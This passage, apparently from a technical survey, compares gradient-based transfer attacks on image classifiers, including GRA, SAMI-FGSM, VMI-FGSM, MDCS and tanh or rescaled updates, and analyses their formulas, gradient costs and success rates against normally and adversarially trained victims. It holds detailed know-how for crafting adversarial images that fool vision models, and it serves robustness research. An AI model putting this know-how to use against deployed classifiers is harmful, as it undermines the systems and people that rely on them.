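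### Weighting by agreement

Zhu, Ren and colleagues, in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Gradient Relevance Attack*, object that a correction from the previous image may not suit the current one. Their attack, GRA, samples around the current image and decides how far to trust the single gradient there:

$$s_t = \frac{G_t \cdot A_t}{\|G_t\|_2\, \|A_t\|_2}, \qquad W_t = s_t\, G_t + (1 - s_t)\, A_t$$

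G_t is again the gradient at x_t, and A_t is the average of N = 20 gradients at points around x_t. When G_t and A_t point in nearly the same direction, their cosine similarity s_t is close to 1, and G_t gets most of the weight because it needs little correction. When s_t is 0.2, A_t gets 80% of the weight. The formula does not first scale G_t and A_t to the same length, so a short A_t influences the weighted sum W_t less than its weight suggests. W_t then replaces the plain gradient in the momentum update.

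GRA samples images around the current one with β = 3.5, so each pixel can change by up to 56 levels, more than twice as much as in VMI-FGSM. It also shortens a pixel's later steps by 6% each time that pixel's running sum changes sign. Each step uses one gradient at the current image and 20 at the sampled images, so ten steps take 210 gradients, the same as for VMI-FGSM.

With this equal amount of computation, GRA averaged 84.4% over the 12 normally trained pairings and 61.0% over the 12 adversarially trained ones, compared with 70.3% and 35.0% for VMI-FGSM. The VMI-FGSM rates match those of Wang and He to the decimal place, so Zhu and colleagues apparently took them from the earlier paper. Their results tables omit MI-FGSM, but Wang and He's averages for it allow a rough comparison with GRA.

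GRA's 14-point lead over VMI-FGSM on normally trained victims does not show how well its weighting works, because the methods also differ in sampling radius, use of the current neighbourhood and GRA's shrinking steps. Zhu and colleagues also tried giving each sampled gradient its own similarity weight, but this brought no benefit. For images built on Inception v3, this version averaged 71.7% over seven models, including the surrogate, against 72.6% for the simpler one.

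### Two attacks named for accumulation

SAMI-FGSM, the stochastic accumulation attack of Feng and colleagues, takes a plain sum over normally distributed points:

$$A(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \nabla_x J(x + r_i,\, y), \qquad r_i \sim \mathcal{N}\left(0, (\delta\epsilon)^d\right)$$

Here d is the number of pixel values and δ = 2.5 sets the sampling range. The notation does not make clear whether δε is a standard deviation, which would equal 40 levels, or a variance. The attack uses the sum from the previous step to adjust the gradient at the current image, as VMI-FGSM does with its correction. If it adds the two, the missing division by N matters because a sum of 500 gradients will usually be much larger than a single gradient.

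With N = 500 and T = 10, the attack needs about 5,000 gradients per image, roughly 24 times as many as VMI-FGSM. Feng and colleagues report that it beat all their baselines, including MI-FGSM, and improved on existing gradient-based attacks by an average of 10.2%. Against four vision transformers, adversarial images generated on Inception v3 succeeded 53.7% of the time, compared with 32.0% for VMI-FGSM. They ran VMI-FGSM with its usual 20 samples, so the comparison does not separate the effect of the new sampling method from the effect of using many more gradients.

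Guo and colleagues use accumulation more as a momentum warm-up. Their attack takes five momentum steps, then resets the image to its original pixel values but keeps the running sum of gradients. The remaining five steps therefore start with a direction based on the earlier gradients.

Five steps of 1.6 levels would use only half the budget, so Guo and colleagues add a second sign step each time, based on a copy of the image with about 10% of its pixels set to zero. Images built on Inception v3 succeeded on average 57.7% of the time on three normally trained victims, compared with 41.4% for MI-FGSM, and 17.5% of the time on three adversarially trained victims, compared with 10.9%. Each step computes two gradients, so the attack needs 20 where MI-FGSM needs 10, although Guo and colleagues describe the method as adding no time because the number of steps stays at ten.

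### Does averaging remove model-specific detail?

The usual explanation for these gains is that averaging keeps the part of the gradient that networks share and cancels much of the detail specific to the surrogate. This resembles the noise explanation for momentum.

A simple model shows what to expect. Suppose each sampled gradient is the sum of a shared part with squared length S and a private part with squared length R, which varies independently from sample to sample. Suppose the victim's gradient has the same shared part and a private part of its own. In a high-dimensional image the private parts are nearly at right angles to everything else, so the cosine similarity between the surrogate's average and the victim's gradient is about

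$$\frac{S}{\sqrt{(S + R/N)(S + R)}}$$

If R is nine times S, the similarity is 0.10 with one sample, 0.19 with five, 0.26 with 20 and 0.31 with 500. It cannot exceed 0.32, because averaging does not reduce the private part of the victim's gradient.

The similarity Wu and colleagues measured increased steadily with the number of samples, both from VGG-13 to VGG-16 and from DenseNet-121 to VGG-13. This is good evidence that averaging removes detail the victim does not share, since otherwise the similarity would have fallen. However, nearby points have similar gradients, so the samples are not fully independent, and averaging any number of them will leave some of this detail.

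The attacks between VGG networks also fit the explanation. The 100-step plain attack beat a single averaged step only in these cases, where the surrogate's fine detail is most likely to be useful on the victim. With VGG-13 as the surrogate, the plain attack reached 90.6% on VGG-19, compared with 84.6% for the averaged step. On ResNet-152, the plain attack reached only 14.3%, compared with 34.4% for the averaged step.

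Perturbation size is unlikely to explain why some multi-step attacks outperform others. With ε = 16, Zhu and colleagues found that MI-FGSM, NI-FGSM and the variance-tuned versions of both changed pixels by an average of between 10 and 11 levels. VMI-FGSM's lead over MI-FGSM therefore comes mostly from the direction of its perturbation.

Averaging might also help the image avoid narrow peaks in the loss, as Dong and colleagues proposed for momentum. The average gradient over noisy copies estimates the gradient of a smoothed loss, in which narrow peaks are lower. Wu and colleagues built images on DenseNet-121, tested them on ResNet-34, and then rotated, blurred or compressed them or added noise. Images from the averaged attacks remained effective much more often than those from the plain attacks, even though the averaging had used only Gaussian noise. This explanation is hard to separate from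 one based on model-specific detail, because a peak that only the surrogate has would be an example of such detail.

### How many samples, and how far away

The attacks use different sampling distributions, so their radii are easier to compare as standard deviations of the noise on each pixel value.

| Attack | Where it samples | Standard deviation | N | Gradients per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
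| Variance-reduced, 5 steps | Gaussian, around the current image | 15 levels | 20 | 100 |
| VMI-FGSM | Uniform, ±24 levels, around the previous image | 14 levels | 20 | 210 |
| EMI-FGSM | Along the previous average gradient | Varies with the gradient | 11 | 110 |
| GRA | Uniform, ±56 levels, around the current image | 32 levels | 20 | 210 |
| SAMI-FGSM | Gaussian, around the previous image | 40 levels, if δε is a standard deviation | 500 | About 5,000 |

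The sampling radius must be large enough for the gradients to differ, or averaging has little effect, but small enough that the sampled points remain relevant. For the one-step attack, Wu and colleagues found that the best σ was about 15 levels with ResNet-18 as the surrogate and about 20 with DenseNet-161. Wang and He found a similar optimum for VMI-FGSM on normally trained victims, at β = 1.5. Even with β = 0.2, which moves each pixel by at most 3.2 levels, VMI-FGSM clearly improved on MI-FGSM.

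Against adversarially trained victims, VMI-FGSM was still improving as β rose past 1.5. GRA did best at β = 3.5 on both kinds of victim. Zhu and colleagues suggest that GRA's weighting lets it use more distant points. This is plausible because GRA keeps part of the current gradient and gives it more weight when it agrees with the surrounding gradients. However, they do not test the radius and the weighting separately.

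In EMI-FGSM, transfer improved as the range of coefficients widened to about ±3, stayed level from ±4 to ±7 and then declined slightly. The spacing of the points along the line hardly mattered, as equally spaced, uniform random and Gaussian coefficients gave success rates within 2 percentage points of one another on each normally trained victim model. Two runs with the same equally spaced coefficients, reported in different parts of the paper, also differed by up to 2 percentage points, so the ranking among the three means little.

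More samples generally helped, but with diminishing returns, as the simple model predicts. VMI-FGSM improved only slowly beyond N = 20, and EMI-FGSM beyond N = 11. GRA levelled off at about 20 samples on normally trained victim models but was still improving past 50 on adversarially trained ones. With five samples (60 gradients), GRA succeeded 78.1% of the time on Inception v4, compared with 76.5% for the Nesterov version of VMI-FGSM using 210 gradients.

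Feng and colleagues found that adding samples remained useful up to much higher counts, and they settled on 500. Increasing the number to 1,000 raised the average success rate by 1.9% and the running time by 98.2%. Their wider sampling region may partly explain why they used more samples than VMI-FGSM, because gradients from more distant points vary more and need more averaging.

### The missing control

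In all of these papers, MI-FGSM uses fewer gradients than the averaged attack it is compared with: 5 versus 100 for the variance-reduced attack, 10 versus 210 for VMI-FGSM, 10 versus 110 for EMI-FGSM, and 10 versus about 5,000 for SAMI-FGSM. The published gains over MI-FGSM therefore combine the effects of averaging and extra computation.

Wu and colleagues' test, which gave both attacks the same number of gradients, shows that not every attack does as well as averaging when given 100 gradients. But they compared averaging with the plain iterative attack, which discards each gradient after one step. A momentum attack with 100 steps would also combine 100 gradients, from points along its path, and could remove some of the same noise.

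Running MI-FGSM for 210 steps would be a fair control only if the step size were tuned. With α = ε/T, each step would be less than 0.1 levels, so neighbouring gradients would be nearly identical and summing them would add little information. Larger steps with clipping would spread the points out. A second control could add fresh noise to the image before computing each of the 210 gradients and average them through momentum. If this matched VMI-FGSM, the benefit would come from sampling a wider region, and collecting 20 gradients before each correction would be unnecessary.

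## Step-size rules and alternatives to the sign

A fair test of MI-FGSM with 210 gradients depends on its step size, which most of the attacks covered so far set to α = ε/T. Under that rule, a pixel reaches the edge of the budget only if its update has the same sign at every step, so even MI-FGSM leaves about a third of the budget unused on average.

### Larger steps with clipping

With a larger α, a pixel can reach its limit in fewer steps, and clipping then holds it there. A larger α also reduces the influence of the attack's early steps on the final image. Crossing a pixel's full range takes 2ε/α steps in the same direction, so a run of that length leaves the pixel at its limit regardless of the earlier steps.

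At α = 1.6 and ε = 16, a pixel needs 20 steps of the same sign to cross from one edge of the budget to the other. The usual attack has only ten steps, so they all count equally towards the pixel's final position. At α = 16 the crossing takes two steps, and if a pixel's last two signs agree, they alone decide where it ends. At α = 32 only the last sign matters, so MI-FGSM would finish at x + ε · sign(g_T), a single step along the sum of T gradients. This resembles the one-step averaged attack, except that the gradients after the first come from images at the edge of the budget instead of noisy copies.

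Large steps also keep the perturbation large when the signs are random. With α = 16 and clipping, a pixel that moved in ten random directions would be about equally likely to end at −16, 0 or +16. The average change would be 10.7 levels, compared with 3.9 at α = 1.6. A gain from a larger α could therefore come partly from the size of the perturbation.

*Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Examples with New Iteration Framework* provides the most direct evidence, testing ten step sizes from 1.6 to 16 levels. Large steps did better against normally trained victims and reached a high success rate sooner, while small steps did better against adversarially trained victims.

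The paper argues that a normally trained victim's loss surface resembles the surrogate's, so even coarse steps find a maximum that the two share. It argues that an adversarially trained victim's surface differs more, so only small steps find a suitable point. This explanation is a conjecture, since the experiment measured success rates and not the similarity of the surfaces. The paper chooses 50 steps with α = 1.6, which requires five times as many gradients as the usual attack.

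### Global momentum initialisation

Large steps can also be useful for gathering gradients, even if the attacker then discards the image they produce. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Global Momentum Initialization*, use them in this way. Their method has two phases:

1. Starting from the clean image with an empty running sum, take five MI-FGSM steps, each ten times the usual length, and clip after every step.
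2. Return to the clean image, keep the running sum, and take ten steps of normal length.

With α = ε/T = 1.6, an exploratory step is 16 levels, so the first one produces the FGSM image. The paper's list of settings gives α as 1, which would make the exploratory steps 10 levels long. The attack needs 15 gradients, compared with 10 for MI-FGSM. A program could avoid computing one of the 15 by reusing the gradient at the clean image, which both phases compute first.

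In the two-pixel example, initialisation corrects MI-FGSM's wrong first step for pixel B. Suppose two exploratory steps return the first two gradients, and the four real steps then return all four. After the exploratory steps, each pixel's sum is 0.50. B's first real gradient reduces its sum to 0.25, which is still positive, and neither sum becomes negative after that. Both pixels end at 116, as they did with the averaged attack.

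The method works well against normally trained victims when the attack does not transform the image. These are averages over 12 pairings with each kind of victim, using four surrogates:

| Attack | Gradients per image | Normally trained victims | Adversarially trained victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 10 | 48.3% | 15.1% |
| MI-FGSM with initialisation | 15 | 60.1% | 15.6% |
| NI-FGSM | 10 | 53.8% | 14.4% |
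| NI-FGSM with initialisation | 15 | 63.8% | 15.6% |

Half as many gradients again thus add 10 to 12 points on normally trained victims, but almost nothing on adversarially trained ones.

Wang, Chen and colleagues also compared the method with an attack that takes the same five large steps and ten small ones without returning to the clean image. Both attacks used momentum, random resizing, gradient smoothing and five scaled copies of the image, so each step required five gradients. All the attacks discussed here used Inception v3 as the surrogate. Over seven models, including the surrogate, they report an average success rate of 81.3% with the restart and 68.1% without it. The comparison is more informative when the victims are separated by type and the ordinary ten-step attack from another of their experiments is included.

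| Steps | Gradients per image | Three normally trained victims | Three adversarially trained victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten small | 50 | 80.7% | 57.1% |
| Five large, then ten small | 75 | 85.8% | 39.9% |
| Five large, restart, then ten small | 75 | 90.9% | 65.7% |

Without the restart, the large steps make the attack more successful against normally trained victims but considerably less successful against adversarially trained ones, as they did in the test of ten step sizes. Ten steps of 1.6 levels can move a pixel from its limit back to its original value but no further, so the early large steps still strongly influence the finished image. After a restart, they affect only the running sum. Attacks with and without the restart use the same number of gradients, so extra computation cannot explain the difference.

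Wang, Chen and colleagues attribute the gain to what they call gradient elimination, meaning that MI-FGSM's first few directions are inconsistent because the running sum contains few gradients. In MI-FGSM, the similarity between the first and third directions was almost 0.3 lower than between the eighth and tenth. With initialisation, the difference fell below 0.1. This is weak evidence for their explanation, because successive running sums overlap. Even if the gradients were pure noise, starting with five of them in the sum would raise the similarity between the first two real steps from 0.5 to about 0.75.

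Other results suggest that the distance explored also matters. Success improved as the exploratory steps grew longer, and levelled off at around ten times the normal length. One exploratory step helped, and five gave most of the gain. A plausible reason is that gradients computed 16 levels away carry less of the same local noise than gradients computed 1.6 levels away. This would also explain why attacks that sample a wide neighbourhood do well.

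The initialised attack needs much less computation than variance tuning (VMI-FGSM). With the same image transformations and Inception v3 as the surrogate, its success rate averaged 81.3% over the seven models, against 81.7% for VMI-FGSM. It took 75 gradients per image, while VMI-FGSM would need about 1,050 with its usual 20 samples. VMI-FGSM did better on the adversarially trained victims, with 72.0% against 65.7%.

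### The effective step of a sign update

Changing α lengthens or shortens every pixel's step equally. Tao and colleagues argue that the underlying problem lies in how the sign function sets the step for each pixel. Any non-zero number's sign is the number divided by its absolute value, so for pixel i with gradient g_i,

$$\alpha \cdot \text{sign}(g_i) = \frac{\alpha}{|g_i|}\; g_i$$

The right-hand side is an ordinary gradient step, which moves the pixel in proportion to its gradient. Its effective step size is α/|g_i|. In the two-pixel example with α = 4, pixel A's gradients of 3, −1, 2 and −1 give effective step sizes of about 1.3, 4, 2 and 4. The effective step size is largest where the gradient is weakest, and it grows without limit near a maximum, where the gradient approaches zero.

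Standard proofs that gradient methods converge require a step size that shrinks over time. Suppose the loss is highest when a pixel is 5 levels above its starting value. With α = 4, I-FGSM moves the pixel to 4 levels above the start, then to 8, and then alternates between the two, never getting closer than 1 level to the peak. For MI-FGSM, the effective step is α divided by the absolute value of the running sum. This step is steadier but need not shrink either. Tao and colleagues followed one randomly chosen pixel value and found that its effective step size did not decay consistently with either attack.

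They connect this with the decline in transfer as the number of steps grows. Their remedy, which they call monotonically decreasing coordinate-wise step sizes (MDCS), remembers the smallest effective step each pixel has had and never lets it grow again. They borrowed the idea from AMSGrad, a training algorithm that applies the same restriction to a popular optimiser called Adam. Applied to MI-FGSM, the update for each pixel is

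$$m_{t+1} = \beta_t\, m_t + \frac{\nabla_x J(x_t, y)}{\|\nabla_x J(x_t, y)\|_1}, \qquad d_{t,i} = \min\left(\frac{1}{|m_{t+1,i}|},\; d_{t-1,i}\right)$$

$$x_{t+1,i} = \text{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\left\{x_{t,i} + \alpha_t\, d_{t,i}\, m_{t+1,i}\right\}$$

Here m is the running sum, β_t is the decay factor, and d_{t,i} is the multiplier for pixel i, which starts at 1. If this starting value never limits the step, d_{t,i} is 1 divided by the largest absolute value that the pixel's running sum has reached so far. The pixel therefore moves by

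$$\alpha_t \cdot \frac{m_{t+1,i}}{\max_{s \le t+1} |m_{s,i}|}$$

A pixel whose running sum has just reached a new record moves by the full α_t, as in MI-FGSM. If its sum has fallen to half of the record, it moves half as far. A pixel's effective step therefore shrinks when its latest gradients have the opposite sign to the earlier ones, rather than shrinking steadily for every pixel.

The printed formula has the same scaling problem as NI-FGSM's look-ahead. The normalised entries are so small that the multiplier would stay at its starting value of 1. Ten steps would then hardly change the image, so the program presumably scales the gradients differently.

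### Transfer results and the larger step

Tao and colleagues compared MDCS-MI with MI-FGSM on three surrogates at ε = 16 and T = 10. Both attacks use ten gradients per image. The averages below are over six victims in each case, including both convolutional networks and transformer-based models:

| Surrogate | MI-FGSM | MDCS-MI |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 35.2% | 39.4% |
| VGG-16 | 47.5% | 49.0% |
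| ViT-B/16, a vision transformer | 52.1% | 56.7% |

MDCS-MI scored higher in all 18 pairings, though often by less than a point. With ResNet-50 as the source model, its largest gain was 7.8 points on VGG-16 and its smallest was 0.2 on PiT-B, a vision transformer. On eight defended models, the average success rate rose from 29.3% to 30.5%, although the rate against the HGD defence fell slightly.

The two attacks differ in step size as well as in the shrinking rule. MI-FGSM moved each pixel by ε/T, or 1.6 levels per step. For MDCS-MI, Tao and colleagues set α_t = εγ/T and chose γ between 2 and 4 by a grid search, which gives a maximum step of 3.2 to 6.4 levels, depending on γ. A pixel whose running sum keeps growing would reach its limit within three to five steps.

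The two-pixel example shows how this can obscure the effect of the rule. With α = 4 and the same running sums as before, MDCS-MI leaves pixel A at 113.3 and pixel B at 108, whereas MI-FGSM left them at 116 and 108. A ends lower under MDCS-MI because it moves less on the second and fourth steps. If α doubles to 8 and the attack clips after every step, both methods take both pixels to 116, so the improvement here comes entirely from the larger step.

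A fair comparison would test MI-FGSM with clipping over the same range of step sizes. The published gains are greater on normally trained victim models than on defended ones, and larger steps alone produced the same pattern in the test of ten step sizes. The rule itself may still help, since taking smaller steps at pixels with conflicting gradients should limit the damage that large steps do late in the attack.

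Tao and colleagues varied γ from 0.25 to 10 for MDCS-MI. The success rate of attacks transferred from ResNet-50 to Inception v3 rose with γ and levelled off at about 47% above γ = 2. In their main results, the rate for the same pair of models is 41.3%, even though γ was in the range where the curve is flat. This gap of about 6 points is unexplained, and it is larger than MDCS-MI's 5-point lead over MI-FGSM on this pair.

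The rule has also had mixed effects on MEF, a stronger attack that averages gradients from several points around the image at each step. With ResNet-50 as the source model, adding MDCS raised MEF's success on four of the six victims by 1.1 to 2.8 points, but lowered it from 65.3% to 58.7% on ViT-B/16 and from 81.1% to 78.8% on PiT-B. Tao and colleagues expect only moderate gains when an attack's momentum is already stable, but this would not explain the 6.6-point loss on ViT-B/16.

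### The convergence theorem

Tao and colleagues prove that the gap between the highest loss available within the budget and the loss their method attains shrinks in proportion to 1/√T:

$$J(x^*) - J(\bar x_T) \le O\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{T}}\right), \qquad \bar x_T = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} x_t$$

Here x* is the image with the highest loss, and x̄_T is the average of the images along the attack's path. Taking four times as many steps halves the bound. The proof tracks the distance between the current image and x*, weighting each pixel by the inverse of its effective step. When the loss is concave, each step reduces this weighted distance by an amount related to how far the loss is from its maximum. Effective steps never grow, so the weights never fall, and most of the terms cancel in the sum over steps. The remaining total grows only like √T, so dividing by T gives a bound proportional to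 1/√T.

The theorem assumes that the loss is concave, meaning that it curves downwards everywhere within the budget and has no separate peaks. Tao and colleagues consider this assumption mild because the region is small and a successful adversarial image has a higher loss than the original, but a loss can rise without being concave. Even a linear classifier's cross-entropy loss is convex in the pixel values, so it curves upwards. Its maximum lies at a corner of the permitted region, and FGSM reaches that corner in one step when there are only two classes.

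The theorem assumes steps that decay as γ/√t, but the experiments keep α_t constant and let only the multiplier shrink. The theorem also applies to the average of the images, while the attacker submits the last one. The constant in its bound grows with the number of pixel values, so the bound is too loose to be informative for a full-sized image and ten steps.

Most importantly, the theorem is about the loss on the surrogate. I-FGSM already fools its surrogate nearly every time, but its images transfer poorly. Reaching a higher maximum of the surrogate's loss would improve transfer only if the victim's loss rose as well. The evidence for MDCS is therefore its measured success rates.

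### Updates that keep more than the sign

Several groups replace the sign function so that pixels with weak gradients move less. In *Fast Gradient Non-sign Methods*, Cheng, Song and colleagues (2021) measure the error introduced by the sign function as the angle between the gradient and its sign. For a gradient of (0.5, 0.1), the sign is (1, 1) and the angle is 33.7 degrees.

To first order, a step along the gradient raises the loss more than a sign step of the same Euclidean length. FGSM's derivation instead limits each pixel's change separately, which favors the sign step. The gradient step gains its advantage by moving pixels with strong gradients further than α, so these pixels can reach their limits early, and clipping then stops them from moving past those limits.

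Cheng and colleagues tested two ways of choosing the scale:

- The fixed-scale version multiplies the gradient by whatever number gives it the same Euclidean length as the sign step.
- The adaptive version ranks the pixel values by gradient magnitude and picks a reference, which moves by exactly α. The others move in proportion to their own gradients.

For normally trained victims, the adaptive version uses the 120,000th weakest of the 268,203 gradient entries as the reference. More than half of the pixel values therefore move by at least α, and one with ten times the reference gradient would use the whole perturbation budget in a single step. With Inception v3 as the surrogate, Cheng and colleagues chose this rank by measuring success on the victims, which a real attacker could not do. They kept the same rank for the other surrogates.

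These are averages over 16 pairings with normally trained victims and 12 with adversarially trained ones. Every attack uses ten gradients.

| | Sign | Fixed scale | Adaptive scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM, normally trained victims | 27.7% | 37.5% | 46.5% |
| MI-FGSM, normally trained victims | 56.6% | 55.4% | 60.0% |
| I-FGSM, adversarially trained victims | 10.5% | 19.0% | 19.5% |
| MI-FGSM, adversarially trained victims | 21.8% | 25.2% | 24.1% |

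The adaptive version adds almost 19 points to I-FGSM on normally trained victim models but only about 3 to MI-FGSM, so most of its benefit seems to overlap with that of momentum. Both techniques stop a weak gradient from undoing a strong one. I-FGSM without the sign still transfers less well than ordinary MI-FGSM. Part of the gain may also come from the larger steps that the adaptive scale allows.

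Han, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Sampling-based Fast Gradient Rescaling Method for Highly Transferable Adversarial Attacks*, keep the differences between pixels but compress them:

$$\text{rescale}(g) = c \cdot \text{sign}(g) \odot \sigma\left(\frac{\log_2|g| - \text{mean}}{\text{standard deviation}}\right), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The mean and standard deviation are those of log₂|g| over all pixel values, and ⊙ denotes entrywise multiplication. With c = 2, a pixel with an average log₂|g| moves by α, one a standard deviation above average moves by 1.46α, and one a standard deviation below moves by 0.54α. No pixel can move by more than 2α in one step. The logarithm prevents a few very strong gradients from dominating the update, as they can when steps are proportional to the gradient.

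With this update, the transfer success rate from Inception v3 to Inception v4 was 82.0%, compared with 44.3% for MI-FGSM. The attack also averages gradients from a chain of random points, each sampled around the previous one, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the rescaling. Averaging without rescaling also produces large gains.

For Zou, Duan and colleagues (2020), in *Making Adversarial Examples More Transferable and Indistinguishable*, the main aim is a less visible perturbation. They replace the sign with the hyperbolic tangent (tanh), which is close to ±1 for large inputs and close to the input itself for small ones. They also replace ordinary momentum with a version of Adam:

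$$x_{t+1} = \text{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\left\{x_t + \alpha_t \tanh\left(\lambda\, \frac{m_{t+1}}{\sqrt{v_{t+1}} + \delta}\right)\right\}$$

Here m is a weighted sum of the gradients so far, v is a weighted sum of their squares, λ sets how quickly the function levels off, and δ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The fraction depends more on how consistent a pixel's gradients have been than on how large they are. After one step, its absolute value is the same for nearly every pixel, because dividing a nonzero number by the square root of its square gives ±1.

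In the two-pixel example, with all weights set to 1, the fraction after four gradients is 3/√15 = 0.77 for pixel A and 6/√18 = 1.41 for pixel B. The tanh gives 0.65 and 0.89, so B, whose gradients agree more, moves further.

Zou and colleagues tested these parts separately, starting from a momentum attack with random resizing and gradient smoothing. They averaged the success rates over six defended models.

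| Change | Success rate | Average change per pixel value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.0% | 10.46 levels |
| Tanh | 82.4% | 9.14 levels |
| Adam | 83.6% | 9.20 levels |
| Tanh and Adam | 83.1% | 7.86 levels |

The two changes together reduced the perturbation by a quarter without lowering success. This supports the view that pixels with weak or inconsistent gradients contribute little to transfer. The improvement in success is too small to matter much to an attacker who cares only about fooling the victim model.

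The full method also increases the step size α_t as the attack proceeds, with the steps adding up to ε. Zou and colleagues reason that an attack, unlike training, doesn't have to settle at a minimum and only has to raise the loss as far as the budget allows. Tao and colleagues instead use effective steps that start large and shrink. Both groups report gains, which suggests that the order of large and small steps matters less than either theory implies, although each method also changes several other things.

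The gains given here for non-sign, rescaled and tanh updates all come from the groups that proposed those updates. The closest thing to an outside check is the targeted-transfer experiment by Zhang, Karjauv and colleagues, in which steps proportional to the gradient beat both I-FGSM and MI-FGSM. It supports keeping gradient magnitudes when there is no momentum, but it does not test Cheng and colleagues' adaptive scale, the logarithmic rescaling or the tanh update.

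## The variants compared under equal settings and by cost

Most of the success rates given so far come from the groups that proposed the attacks, each of which used its own surrogates and baselines. In February 2026, Wang, Ge and colleagues published a benchmark that compares 27 gradient-based attacks under the same settings. They used ResNet-50 to generate all the adversarial images from the same 1,000 originals, resized to 224 by 224 pixels, with ε = 16, T = 10 and α = 1.6. The seven undefended victim models are three convolutional networks (VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception-v3) and four vision transformers (ViT, PiT, Visformer and Swin). The five defended victims are an adversarially trained model, HGD, randomised smoothing, NRP and DiffPure.

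Xiaosen Wang, the benchmark's first author, also led the papers that introduced VMI-FGSM and EMI-FGSM. Several attacks from other groups score higher than both, so there is little sign that the benchmark favours Wang's attacks.

### Success rates without the surrogate

The published averages cover 13 models, but one of them is ResNet-50, which the attacks were crafted on, so only the other 12 measure transfer. The iterative attacks fool ResNet-50 almost every time, while FGSM fools it 49.2% of the time, so including it raises the iterative attacks' averages more. Removing it lowers I-FGSM's average by 6.0 points and FGSM's by 1.6.

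The benchmark specifies the number of sampled points only in its code, so the gradient counts below assume the settings in the papers that introduced each attack. The table includes three attacks for comparison: DIM, which adds random resizing and padding to MI-FGSM; GRA, which weights the current gradient by its agreement with gradients at neighbouring points; and MEF, the highest-scoring gradient-based attack in the benchmark.

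| Attack | Gradients per image | Published average, 13 models | Average over the 12 victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1 | 30.3% | 28.7% |
| I-FGSM | 10 | 27.7% | 21.7% |
| MI-FGSM | 10 | 38.3% | 33.1% |
| NI-FGSM | 10 | 40.0% | 35.0% |
| MI-FGSM with DIM | 10 | 49.6% | 45.6% |
| MI-FGSM with global initialisation | 15 | 44.7% | 40.1% |
| EMI-FGSM | 110 | 54.7% | 50.9% |
| MEF | 200 | 77.5% | 75.7% |
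| VMI-FGSM | 210 | 52.7% | 48.8% |
| GRA | 210 | 67.9% | 65.4% |

FGSM beats I-FGSM on all 12 victims. This fits the earlier results with α = ε/T.

### What the extra gradients buy

MI-FGSM uses ten gradients where FGSM uses one, and it raises the average by 4.5 points (before rounding), or about half a point per extra gradient. Without momentum, the nine extra gradients lower the average by 7.0 points. NI-FGSM's look-ahead adds 1.9 points to MI-FGSM's average without using more gradients.

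EMI-FGSM adds 17.8 points to MI-FGSM with 100 more gradients, or 0.18 points per gradient. VMI-FGSM adds 15.7 points with 200 more, or 0.08 points per gradient. Both add less per gradient than MI-FGSM adds over FGSM. But the elevenfold increase in computation from MI-FGSM to EMI-FGSM gains 17.8 points, while the tenfold increase from FGSM to MI-FGSM gains only 4.5, so an attacker who can easily compute a hundred gradients has little reason to stop at ten.

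Global initialisation requires little computation by either measure. Its five exploratory gradients add 7.0 points, an average of 1.4 points each. Most of this gain comes from undefended victims, where the average rises from 34.3% to 44.2%, compared with a rise from 31.5% to 34.5% on defended ones. The method's own paper reports the same pattern.

### How the choice of victims affects the average

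An average over 12 victims depends on which victims the benchmark includes. The following table splits the results into three groups.

| Attack | Three convolutional networks | Four vision transformers | Five defended victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 45.2% | 16.0% | 28.9% |
| I-FGSM | 29.3% | 12.3% | 24.6% |
| MI-FGSM | 49.6% | 22.8% | 31.5% |
| NI-FGSM | 54.9% | 24.7% | 31.4% |
| EMI-FGSM | 76.9% | 44.4% | 40.6% |
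| VMI-FGSM | 65.0% | 46.7% | 40.8% |

EMI-FGSM appears to beat VMI-FGSM with about half the computation, but its lead comes entirely from the convolutional networks. VMI-FGSM does slightly better on the transformers, and the two are level on the defended victims. At these rates, a benchmark with one convolutional network and six transformers would have put VMI-FGSM narrowly ahead. EMI-FGSM is still more efficient, since it does about as well on the transformers and defended victims with 100 fewer gradients.

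NI-FGSM's advantage over MI-FGSM also depends on the victim model. It gains 5.3 points on the convolutional networks and 1.8 on the transformers, but shows no gain on the defended models. This agrees with most of the smaller comparisons described earlier.

FGSM, I-FGSM and MI-FGSM have nearly equal rates against the adversarially trained model (39.7% to 40.6%), and even MEF reaches only 47.6% there. The three basic attacks are just as close against randomised smoothing (26.2% to 27.4%). Leaving out both victims lowers I-FGSM's average from 21.7% to 19.4% and widens MI-FGSM's lead over FGSM from 4.5 to 5.2 points.

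DiffPure is the only victim on which FGSM beats MI-FGSM, by 15.8% to 13.3%. NI-FGSM scores 12.7% against it and I-FGSM 8.7%. The gap between FGSM and MI-FGSM is about one and a half standard errors for two independent samples of 1,000 images, so it could be partly chance. If it is real, FGSM's larger perturbation may survive purification better. Either way, MI-FGSM's nine extra gradients and running sum bring no visible benefit against this defence.

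### Random resizing at one gradient per step

DIM belongs to a different family of attacks, which change the image before computing its gradient. Wang, Lin and colleagues configure it so that each step has a 50% chance of resizing the 299-pixel image to a random width between 299 and 329 pixels and padding it to 330. The surrogate processes the resulting image, and backpropagation computes the gradient with respect to the original pixels. The attack then updates the running sum and moves the image as MI-FGSM does.

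Each step still needs only one gradient. That gradient takes slightly more computation when the attack resizes the image, because a 330-pixel image has 22% more pixels than a 299-pixel one. With a 50% chance of resizing, this adds roughly 11% on average to the arithmetic in a convolutional surrogate, which is negligible next to the elevenfold computation of EMI-FGSM.

In the benchmark, DIM raises MI-FGSM's average from 33.1% to 45.6%, about four fifths of VMI-FGSM's gain, while computing one twenty-first as many gradients. The two are almost equal on the convolutional networks, at 64.8% for DIM and 65.0% for VMI-FGSM, but VMI-FGSM is ahead by about 6 points on the transformers and 3 on the defended victims.

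A likely reason is that momentum already adds up ten gradients, but they come from neighbouring images and share much of their surrogate-specific detail. Random resizing makes the gradients more varied, so the running sum can cancel more of that detail. DIM is therefore close to the missing control, which would add fresh noise before each gradient, except that DIM changes the image's scale and position instead. DIM shows that an attack can get much of the benefit of a wide sample without computing 20 gradients before each step.

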